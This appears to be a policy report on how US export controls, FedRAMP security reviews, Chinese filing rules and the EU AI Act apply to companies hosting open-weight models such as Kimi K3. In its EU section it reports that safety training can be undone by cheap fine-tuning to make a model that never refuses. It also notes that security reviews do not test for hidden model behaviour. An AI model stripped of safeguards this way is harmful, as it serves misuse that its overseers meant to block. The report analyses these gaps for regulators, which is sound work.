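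William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. He says this has happened with night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption. He doesn't think loose controls work either, because some of the technology then reaches China and Russia.

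### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal basis for this letter was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

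In export law, a company can "export" something without sending it abroad. If an American firm shows controlled technical plans to a visiting Chinese engineer in Ohio, the law treats that as a "deemed export" to China. Rozenshtein observes that a model's weights fit this idea fairly well. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect foreign employees who work with the files. To cover customers, Commerce has to treat either the use of the model or its answers as the export.

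Commerce's own advice makes the first option difficult. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security told a cloud company that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the company was not sending its customers any equipment, software or technology. Sending them controlled software would still be an export. A November 2014 opinion extended this reasoning to software that customers use only on the provider's servers. As DeButts explains, letting a foreigner use controlled software this way does not export it to the user. In 2016 the bureau added that potential access to technology does not by itself count as its release. Someone who asks Fable a question and reads the reply sees none of the model's weights or source code.

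The government's best counterargument is distillation. If a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, then selling answers gradually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers the source code but not the finished program. That is a good answer for a customer who asks a few hundred questions, but it is less convincing for a company that collects billions of tokens, as US agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing. Commerce could, however, restrict bulk collection without cutting off every foreigner.

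The other option is to treat particular answers from a model as exports. Export rules cover information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, and Just Security argues that it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote it. Plans for a missile guidance system are equally dangerous either way. The Law Reform Institute and a specialist in arms-export rules tested publicly available models and concluded that the problem was real.

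This theory could apply to a company that hosts K3 as easily as to Anthropic, because publishing a model's weights does not publish every answer it can produce. It is also unclear who the exporter would be. The 2009 advice treated the customer as the exporter of the data it processed on rented machines, but when a customer asks K3 a question, the answer comes from software that the host chose and runs. Still, the theory would cover only a small fraction of answers, excluding translations, summaries and most computer code, so it could not justify a ban on all foreign users.

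These legal doubts helped Anthropic little in practice. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, because ignoring it risked prosecution. A small host would have even less reason to fight such an order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if the companies stay out of the government's voluntary pre-release reviews.

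### Two attempts at a clearer rule

Commerce had once tried to control model weights through a published rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded published weights, as Gomes notes, so K3 would have been exempt however capable it was. The rule also did not cover ordinary inference services, because a company that kept a closed model on its own servers and sold answers abroad was not sending anyone the weights.

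There were practical reasons to leave open models out of the rule. Just Security argues that export controls on them would force developers to check who downloads the files, which would destroy the main benefit of openness while doing little about foreign risks. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole rule. That removed the only category under which Commerce could have listed Fable's weights, which may be why Lutnick resorted to a letter.

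The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle some questions the Diffusion Rule left open. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The new bill was still awaiting Senate action in May, when Tan (2026) examined it in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. The bill would make remote access a kind of export, but it would not ban anything by itself. Commerce would first have to write rules, and cloud companies would then have to verify that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed.

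Supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. One Shanghai start-up used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Because the bill focuses on hardware, it could also affect hosts of open models. K3's weights are Chinese and public, but they run in Virginia on an Nvidia server, which is controlled American technology. A foreigner who buys K3's answers is using that server from abroad, even if only for a few seconds.

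Commerce's rules would determine whether that counted as remote access. Tan suggests strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audits of customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing. Rules like those would affect almost no one who buys tokens. If Commerce instead required a licence for every foreign user of a controlled chip, K3's hosts would be in the position Anthropic was in on June 12.

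### An American host with customers abroad

In his September article, Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* is more sceptical, arguing that they work only at physical chokepoints, where officials can track equipment by serial number. The Fable shutdown suggests that a hosted service can also be a chokepoint if one company controls all the copies of the model, but a company that hosts K3 controls only its own copies.

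Suppose a company in Virginia hosts K3 and sells answers to a software start-up in Jakarta. Export rules generally don't apply to software that its maker has published without restricting who may pass it on. Commerce could argue that K3's weights are not fully public, because Moonshot's licence sets special terms for large hosts. But the exception concerns who may pass the software on, and anyone may still download K3's weights and share them.

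The host's legal position depends mostly on who the customer is and what the host sends.

| What the American host does | Position under current US rules |
|---|---|
| Sells ordinary answers to the Jakarta start-up | Probably not an export |
| Sells answers to a person under US sanctions | Generally prohibited |
| Runs K3 for a Chinese company it knows works for military intelligence | May need a licence |
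| Returns an answer containing controlled technical information | Possibly an export, but unsettled |
| Sends the start-up a copy of the published weights | Probably unrestricted |
| Sends the start-up weights that the host has retrained and kept private | May need a licence, depending on the customer and country |
| Ships AI chips to a data centre abroad | Needs a licence for some countries and data centres |

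If the host fine-tunes K3 for the start-up and keeps the new weights private, the exception for published software does not apply to them. But with the Diffusion Rule gone, no listed category covers model weights, so the host would normally need a licence only for restricted customers or destinations.

Most of these restrictions would be the same if the host served Meta's Llama instead of K3. The host has to screen for sanctioned customers and respond when it learns that a customer works for a foreign military, but it doesn't have to establish every user's nationality, which would be harder for a small company.

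If Commerce ordered American hosts to refuse all foreigners, the start-up in Jakarta could still buy K3 from a host in another country or from Moonshot itself, whereas foreign customers who lost Fable had to choose a different model. American hosts would lose the income from foreign customers, and they might lose their American customers too if they couldn't verify nationality. US intelligence agencies could also lose a source of information. Tan notes that surveillance law allows them to collect data about foreigners overseas from American cloud companies, which is also a reason for some foreign customers to prefer a host elsewhere.

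An order would be harder to get around if the US government also limited foreign hosts' access to advanced chips, because K3 needs so much memory. But the government would have to restrict sales to ordinary data centres in friendly countries, and the limits would not stop hosts that use Huawei's chips.

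## FedRAMP: what a security review of cloud services costs and whom it favours

The US government already reviews the security of cloud companies that process federal agencies' data, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The White House budget office set it up in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs it. Unlike the export order on Fable, FedRAMP concerns how a company protects its systems, and it has a fifteen-year record of costs and delays. A government that wanted to review every host of open-weight models would probably borrow from it.

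### How a service gets approved

Suppose a host wants to sell a model to the Department of Veterans Affairs. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the traditional process. The host first works out how much harm a security failure could do to the agency. The service's impact level is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, as in police or health systems. Higher levels require more controls, which are specific protections such as encrypting data or removing a departing employee's access. The latest version of the traditional rules has 156 controls at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high.

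The host writes a plan showing how it meets each control, then hires an independent assessor from a list of firms that FedRAMP recognises. The assessor tests the system and reports any problems. The host fixes what it can and sets dates for fixing the rest. The department, acting as the host's sponsor, reads these documents and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. If it can, it authorises the service, and FedRAMP checks the documents and lists the service in a public marketplace.

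Other agencies can then reuse the file. Draft rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in May forbid agencies to add their own security requirements unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service. To make that clearer, FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It has also renamed the low, moderate and high levels Classes B, C and D.

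Cloud providers must keep doing security work after approval. Vanta's *FedRAMP requirements*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, lists monthly vulnerability scans, incident reports and progress reports on known flaws, plus a new assessment every year. Agencies don't always carry out their own duties. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully implemented three key security practices for only three of the systems.

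### What the review would catch at a model host

FedRAMP is best suited to preventing leaks of customer data. Its controls on encryption, staff access and logging would protect the prompts a host stores much as they protect a database of tax records.

FedRAMP is less suited to detecting altered weights. The host has to scan its systems and fix flaws, and an assessor could ask how it confirms that its copy of a model matches the developer's. But the controls come from a general NIST catalogue that predates the market in hosted open models, and they were not designed to settle whether a host may compress K3 to fewer bits or must tell customers when it does.

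The assessor examines the system around the model and does not look for hidden behaviour in the weights, so a host could in principle pass at the highest level while serving DeepSeek's easily hijacked R1-0528. When FedRAMP began prioritising some AI services in August 2025, its published criteria included login systems and keeping customers' data separate, but none required testing how a model behaves (FedRAMP, 2025).

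FedRAMP also does little about misuse by customers. An agency controls which of its employees can log in, so the host has less need to find out who they are. A host selling to the public would need different checks.

Since November 2, the marketplace has listed the outside services that each product relies on and marked those without certification, according to FedRAMP (2026). This would be useful to anyone buying a hosted model, because those services could include the company that actually runs it.

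### Costs and waiting times

There are no official figures for what a review costs now. Companies hire and pay their own assessors, so FedRAMP has "no insight into these costs", according to its *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (January 2026). That document proposed making companies report what they paid. Companies objected that the prices were none of FedRAMP's business, and some commenters warned that firms might falsify the numbers. FedRAMP dropped the proposal in February (*Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, 2026).

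The best audit evidence on cost is GAO's 2024 report. Eight companies estimated that they had each spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million to get approval. The total was $12.4 million, an average of about $1.55 million. Four of them left out their labour and contractors, so the true average was probably higher. One company's $367,000 covered only its assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which included staff, contractors, the assessor and changes to its infrastructure.

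Those figures don't include the yearly cost of staying approved, and the only official estimate of that cost is ten years old. According to ExecutiveGov, Matt Goodrich, then FedRAMP's director, used data from four companies to estimate that approval cost $2.25 million and monitoring another $1 million a year. Federal Times (2016) breaks the approval cost into $1.1 million for engineering, $500,000 for the assessor, $400,000 for documentation and $250,000 for reviews and updates. FedRAMP has changed its process since then, and four companies are a very small sample.

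Other estimates come from companies that sell help with FedRAMP. Federal News Network's *New report tries to bust FedRAMP myths about cost, usage* reports that Coalfire, a large assessor with an interest in making assessments look affordable, put the cost of approval at $350,000 to $865,000. Fitzgerald (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x*, writes that the old process was really feasible only for companies with budgets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Fitzgerald works for Secureframe, which sells software for the new automated process and benefits if the old one looks impractical.

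Agencies that sponsor a service also pay. Most of the sponsorship cost figures GAO collected were between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, and Veterans Affairs estimated an average of $380,000. These costs help explain why four companies, two of them small, told GAO they had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted the companies' products but did not want to do the work of sponsoring them.

GSA estimated in August 2025 that an authorization took about five weeks, down from an average of more than a year in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). Fitzgerald describes the five weeks as the time for reviewing an application, so a company also has to allow months to prepare one.

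The number of approved services has grown from 300 in April 2023 to 557 in November 2026, according to FedRAMP. But NASA officials told auditors for GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) that FedRAMP's list covers less than 1% of the cloud services sold commercially. Of the 24 large agencies in that study, 15 had difficulty finding approved suppliers, and Interior Department officials said that small companies generally lacked the resources to get approved. The housing department had started buying from an approved company when the company gave up its authorization because keeping it cost too much, so the department had to start again with another supplier.

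### The 20x reform and the priority for AI

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. Under the old process, a company might write a document describing how its administrators log in. Under 20x, its systems produce machine-readable evidence of how the administrators actually log in, which software can check repeatedly. A company also no longer needs an agency to sponsor it.

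FedRAMP tried this out before opening it to everyone. FedRAMP's *Timeline* records that it initially approved 12 of 26 submissions at the low level and 8 of 14 at the moderate level, and later approved more. According to *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP then opened Class A, a new entry level, to all companies on August 3, and Classes B and C on August 31.

By November, only 37 of the 557 certified services had come through 20x, some under the pilots' lighter rules. Fitzgerald reports 11 Class A certifications by November 10. The first Class C certification under the full rules went to the AI company Perplexity on October 29, 19 months after the reform began. 20x still has no route to Class D, the highest level, and FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the old process on June 11, 2027.

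FedRAMP prioritised AI chatbots and similar tools that federal employees would use routinely. To qualify, a company had to show demand from at least five large agencies or get a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. A small AI company therefore no longer needed an agency to sponsor it, but it still needed that demand or recommendation to get priority.

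OpenAI was the first company on the priority list and planned to have its low-level authorization by early November 2025. After a long government shutdown that autumn, GSA (2025) expected the first three AI authorizations in January. OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level in April, for ChatGPT Enterprise and its service for developers. The process sped up for companies whose services agencies already wanted, but this is little evidence of how an unknown host would have fared.

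### Which hosts of open models have approval

Amazon has the clearest position. In June, AWS (2026) announced that two open-weight model families, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron, had approval at FedRAMP's High level within Bedrock, in the part of its cloud reserved for government work. According to AWS, Meta's Llama already had the same approval there. The announcement included no Chinese models, although Amazon sells several to other customers.

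Approval is harder to confirm for specialised hosts. Spheron, which rents out graphics processors, wrote in 2026 that none of nine specialised clouds, including Together AI, Lambda and Nebius, claimed a FedRAMP authorization. CoreWeave was seeking one through a new federal division. Spheron competes with these companies, and its list leaves out Fireworks, Groq and Cerebras. Routers may also lack authorization. Future AGI (2026), which sells a gateway for passing requests to models, wrote in May that no start-up in its field had full authorization.

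If these accounts are right, a federal agency that wants to use an open model has two main options, which are to buy access from a hyperscaler or to run the model itself. FedRAMP doesn't require this, but hyperscalers had approved clouds before these models existed and could add the models to them, while a specialised host has to get its whole service approved first.

### What the review adds to the price of a token

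A review costs roughly the same however many tokens a host serves, so a small host pays more per token. Suppose the review costs $1.5 million a year. That adds 12.5 cents per million tokens for a host that serves 12 trillion tokens a year, and 0.15 cents per million for one that serves 1,000 trillion.

Both yearly sales volumes are assumptions, because there are no good public figures for hosts, but the cost comes from the evidence above. The table spreads the initial cost of approval over three years and adds Goodrich's figure of $1 million a year for monitoring.

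| Initial cost of approval | Total cost per year | Added per million tokens, small host | Added per million tokens, large host |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (lowest in GAO's report) | $1.10 million | 9.2 cents | 0.11 cents |
| $1.55 million (average in GAO's report) | $1.52 million | 12.6 cents | 0.15 cents |
| $2.25 million (Goodrich, 2016) | $1.75 million | 14.6 cents | 0.18 cents |
| $3.7 million (highest in GAO's report) | $2.23 million | 18.6 cents | 0.22 cents |

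The assumed $1.5 million is close to the total calculated from GAO's average, but most of that total comes from the old monitoring figure. If automation cut monitoring to $200,000 a year, the average company's total would fall to about $720,000, or 6 cents per million tokens for the small host.

Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens, $10 for output and 20 cents for cached input. Without caching, the request that Umans used in its speed tests, which had about eight input tokens for every output token, would cost an average of $2.87 per million tokens. At that price, the 12.6 cents for the review would be 4.4% of the small host's revenue. If 96% of the input were cached, as on OpenRouter's busiest K3 offer, the average price would fall to $1.33 and the review would take 9.5%. The large host would lose about 0.1% of its revenue.

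A company with thin margins could lose most of its profit that way. At $1.33 per million tokens, even the small host in this example takes in about $16 million a year. A host with a twelfth of its traffic would take in $1.3 million, less than the review costs.

A large host's review might well cost more, because the host has more data centres and staff to examine. But the review would have to cost about $125 million a year for both hosts to pay the same per token.

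Delay could cost a new host more than the review itself, because the assessor needs a working system to test. Renting the four B300 servers that Umans recommends for basic production would cost about $290,000 for five weeks and $3 million for a year. A host could save money by testing on a smaller system, but it would still earn nothing from the service while it waited.

### Ways to lighten the burden

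FedRAMP has lighter requirements for some services, based on how sensitive the data is rather than the size of the company. A government could instead ask less of small hosts, but source code stolen from a small host is as useful to a thief as code stolen from Amazon. An exemption based on size would also mean that a host that grew slightly past the limit suddenly had to spend $1.5 million a year. Basing the requirements on the data a host accepts would avoid both problems, although a small host would then have to turn away some of the most valuable customers.

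Accepting audits that a company has already passed is cheaper still. Many cloud companies have a SOC 2 report from a private audit of their security, and FedRAMP accepts a recent one for entry at Class A. Wider acceptance has proved difficult. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, supports recognising more audits but warns that their controls and testing methods differ. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* notes that no participants in the first 20x pilot were interested in reusing assessments such as SOC 2. Even GovRAMP, a similar programme for state and local governments, is still asking FedRAMP for a fast track for companies that GovRAMP has approved.

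A small host could instead run its service on a platform that already has approval, and inherit some of that platform's controls. If the platform's owner guards the building and patches the operating system, the host doesn't have to demonstrate those controls again. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, reached the high level in May through Second Front's platform, according to Second Front (2026). This is probably the most practical shortcut for a start-up, but the start-up would have to pay the platform's owner. If the owner is Amazon or Microsoft, the start-up would be paying a competitor that sells the same models. A host that keeps its prices low by running its own chips would benefit least.

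Public funding would avoid that dependence. Paying $1.5 million for each of the 19 hosts that OpenRouter listed for K3 would cost the government $28.5 million a year. It could spend less by paying only for the assessors, but they accounted for less than a quarter of the initial cost in Goodrich's breakdown. Engineering cost more than twice as much as the assessors, and a government might reasonably object to paying for security that a company should have had anyway.

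Certification can also pay for itself by bringing in sales. *Securealities*, a 2017 report by the assessor Coalfire, found that more than 40% of approved companies had less than $100 million in revenue, which is good evidence that approval isn't limited to the largest companies. But the figure leaves out companies that gave up or never applied, and a company with $90 million in revenue is still more than five times the size of the small host in the example. If the small host kept 20 cents of every dollar of federal sales after running costs, it would need $7.5 million of those sales a year, nearly half its present revenue, to cover a $1.5 million review.

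A host might also have to compete with companies that charge almost nothing. In November 2025, GSA (2025) announced that Perplexity would sell its service for 25 cents per agency. At that price, sales to all 24 of the largest agencies would bring in $6. Perplexity presumably hopes for larger contracts later, but a host that depends on this year's sales can't wait as long.

### If every host needed approval

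The company that gave up its authorization while the housing department was buying from it could still sell to everyone else. Under a rule for the whole market, it would have had to close the service or keep paying. A company that forgoes certification risks only its federal sales, so it can weigh those sales against the cost, and some will sensibly decide that certification isn't worth it. A general rule would remove that choice, even for a host whose customers only summarise public documents.

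A general rule would also have to replace the agency's role in FedRAMP. An agency receives a file of evidence about a service, and one of its officials decides whether the service is safe enough for a particular use. A small software firm that sends its code to K3 has no such official, so the government would have to make one decision for all of a host's customers, however they used the model.

Some costs would be lower if the same rule applied to every customer, because a host could run one system for all of them. Several companies told GAO that they had to duplicate security work because they kept a separate system for federal customers. A single system would also avoid the gap that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes, where the government version initially lacks some features of the commercial one.

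The number of reviews would be manageable if the rule covered only hosts, since Gao and colleagues catalogued 33 providers and FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025. Approving every new model at every host would be much harder. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Amazon announced the model's approval at FedRAMP's high level more than ten months later. Moonshot replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro less than three months after publishing K3's weights. If approval had taken as long as it did for Amazon, hosts would have received permission to sell K3 long after customers had moved on to its successor.

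Small hosts would also find it harder to pass the cost on to customers. A company that sells to federal agencies can charge them more, because it competes mainly with others that have paid for approval. But in the open market, the small host would need to raise its price by 12.6 cents per million tokens to cover the review, and its largest competitor by only 0.15 cents. Customers who choose a host through a router that favours low prices would see the difference immediately.

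## What laws in China, the European Union and US states already require of hosts

FedRAMP applies only to hosts that want federal agencies as customers. In China, any company must complete a government filing before it offers the public a chatbot or similar AI service, even if another company developed the model. The new AI laws in the European Union and several American states mostly regulate developers, and hosts' security duties there come from older privacy and cybersecurity laws.

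### How China approves a service

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, regardless of who trained the model. Providers include companies that sell access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model, so the Measures apply to hosts. They exempt companies that run a model only for their own staff, but it is less clear whether a host that sells only to other businesses is serving "the public".

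In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general chatbot, must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, note in their overview of Chinese AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, that earlier rules on synthetic content also require filing by "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. A host may therefore have to file even if the public sees only a customer's app.

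The company applies to its provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the documents and tests the service. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, makes the final decision. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", and most of the assessment concerns the content the service generates.

The tests follow TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 and later developed into a national standard. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and leaks of trade secrets. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Assessors put 1,000 of them to the service, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

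The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, but it may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore can't pass by blocking every mention of politics. It must also maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.

Officials test the finished service, including its filters. K3 could therefore pass in Moonshot's own app but fail when another company hosts the same weights without Moonshot's filters.

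These rules would do little to stop an intruder from stealing prompts. To prevent that, China relies on a separate scheme under its Cybersecurity Law, which grades computer systems from one to five by how much harm a failure could do. Systems at level three and above generally need an outside assessment every year. The scheme resembles FedRAMP but isn't limited to companies that sell to the government.

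China also requires the identity check that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and never adopted. Its rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number. The check costs a host very little because Chinese phone companies have already checked the customer's identity document. It also lets the authorities easily connect a prompt with a name.

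### How many services have passed, and how long it takes

Companies whose product directly calls an already filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration, which the local office handles. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 446 services completed the full filing in 2025 and local offices registered another 330 applications. The 2026 figures come from two official announcements recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its later entry of the same name.

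| Period | Full filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to April 2026 | 120 | 95 |
| Total by the end of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

A growing share of companies are using registration, which is the lighter route. Before 2025 there was about one registration for every three full filings, and in early 2026 there were almost four for every five. The regulator publishes the services that pass but not how many fail or give up, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

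There is little evidence on how long filing delays companies. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that filing in Beijing now takes two months on average, according to the city government, which credits one-to-one guidance for applicants. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts the capital's share of the country's filed models at about 30%, so the average covers many applicants, though other provinces may be slower. The city's figure is self-reported and probably leaves out the time a company spends preparing its questions and keyword lists.

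Even with a two-month filing process, a host that started on the day Moonshot published K3's weights would have had only about four weeks to sell the model before K3.1 Pro appeared.

Small companies can avoid most of this work by building on a filed model, and the filing system has not stopped people from starting AI businesses. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* counts 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. But fewer than 1,400 services had been filed or registered by the end of April, so most of the new companies must lack an approved public service of their own. They may sell to businesses, supply technology for another company's product or ignore the rules.

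Companies that ignore the rules run some risk of enforcement. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a clean-up campaign. The campaign also removed more than six million pieces of illegal content, so the regulator may have acted against many of those products because of their content rather than a failure to file.

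The effect of the content tests on the models is hard to measure. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Communist Party talking points more often in Chinese than in English. Training models to pass the tests could explain this difference, but so could ordinary Chinese training text. American hosts of Chinese models get any political training in the weights, but not the filters and keyword lists that the developer runs on its own servers.

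### Hosting someone else's weights in China

A Chinese company that wants to host K3 has to find out which procedure applies. According to MLex, registration covers products that call a filed model "via APIs or other means". A product that sends requests to Moonshot's own service clearly qualifies. A host that runs a downloaded copy isn't calling that service, though running an unmodified copy might count as "other means". The local office decides, so a host would be wise to ask it before renting chips.

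If the host retrains the model, it will probably need a full filing, since the earlier tests were run on a different version. A host of Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss would face a greater obstacle, because under TC260-003, companies building on another firm's foundation model were to use one that had already been filed. This gives Chinese developers an advantage in their home market much like the one the dropped White House order would have given American developers.

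The Measures allow the regulator to have foreign services blocked if they don't comply, so an American host can't avoid the rules by serving Chinese customers from servers in Virginia.

Once approved, a host in China must keep users' prompts confidential and label AI-generated content. If the service produces illegal content, the host must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. If a user does something illegal with the service, the host must warn, restrict or cut off that user and keep a record. American proposals for hosts have nothing as detailed on misuse, but the Chinese procedure applies to someone writing about the Tiananmen massacre as well as to someone planning a cyberattack.

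### Who counts as the provider in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

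A third-party host is normally not the provider. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. Moonshot should likewise be the provider of K3, because it developed the model and was the first to offer it. "Placing on the market" means supplying a model in the EU for the first time, so a company that starts hosting K3 after others have done so there does not place it on the market. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, and a developer outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there.

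The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

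K3 almost certainly doesn't qualify for the exemption. The guidelines rule out licences that require separate commercial agreements for particular uses or set conditions based on scale, and K3's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot's earlier K2 had a better claim. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K2's licence only added a duty to display the model's name in very large products. The guidelines allow attribution conditions.

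The exemption also doesn't apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used to train K3, but it trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 probably exceeds the threshold. Its provider would then also have to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

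These duties fall on Moonshot. It can test the weights before release, but it can't report an intrusion at a host in Frankfurt unless the host tells it.

### When the developer stays out of Europe

Some developers try to avoid EU law by excluding Europe from their licences. Tencent released its image model Hunyuan Image 3.0 under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). A German host that ran the model would have no licence to do so and might also take on Tencent's legal duties.

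Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU is not the provider there. Another company that then builds the model into an AI system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. The guidelines don't cover a host that neither developed the model nor built a system around it, and only sells the model's answers through an API. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply, so it would probably try to treat the host as the provider, but a court might disagree. If the Commission won, the host would have to summarise training data it had never seen.

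Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold the licence from companies based in the EU but allow Europeans to use products that include the model. An American host could therefore serve European customers, while a host based in Frankfurt could not run the model. Since Meta hasn't ruled out use in the EU, it probably remains the provider.

Such exclusions can be temporary. *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* (VentureBeat) reports that Tencent dropped the geographic restrictions on its language model Hy3 when it released the full version.

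### When a host changes the model

A host that modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the host can't find out or estimate how much computing its training took, the cutoff is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

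Hardly any host will reach that threshold. The 16 B200 chips that can hold K3 would need almost three years at full theoretical speed to reach it. Fine-tuning K3 on 100 million tokens would take about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold, and compressing the weights to fewer bits takes little or no training. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the threshold and that it is mainly meant for the future.

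Gomes calls this a blind spot because the most dangerous changes are among the cheapest. He cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on ten examples for less than $0.20. A host could sell a version of K3 that never refuses a request and stay far below the threshold.

The gap may be narrower than he suggests. The test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. The Commission could argue that removing K3's safeguards changes its systemic risk, however little computing the removal took. But the Commission would first have to discover the change, and a host that relied on the published figure would have a reasonable defence.

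### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

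The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Act directs this power at providers, and it is unclear whether other hosts would have to stop serving K3 if the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall it.

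The Act also regulates AI systems, which are finished products built around a model. A host that puts a public chat page in front of K3 becomes the provider of that system. It must tell users they are talking to an AI and mark the output in a way machines can detect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marking, a deadline that has just passed. The regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

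The amendments added one duty that deals directly with misuse. Since December 2 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include prompt filters, limits on use and ways of detecting abuse. A host that offers an image model through its own website would need such safeguards even if the developer supplied none.

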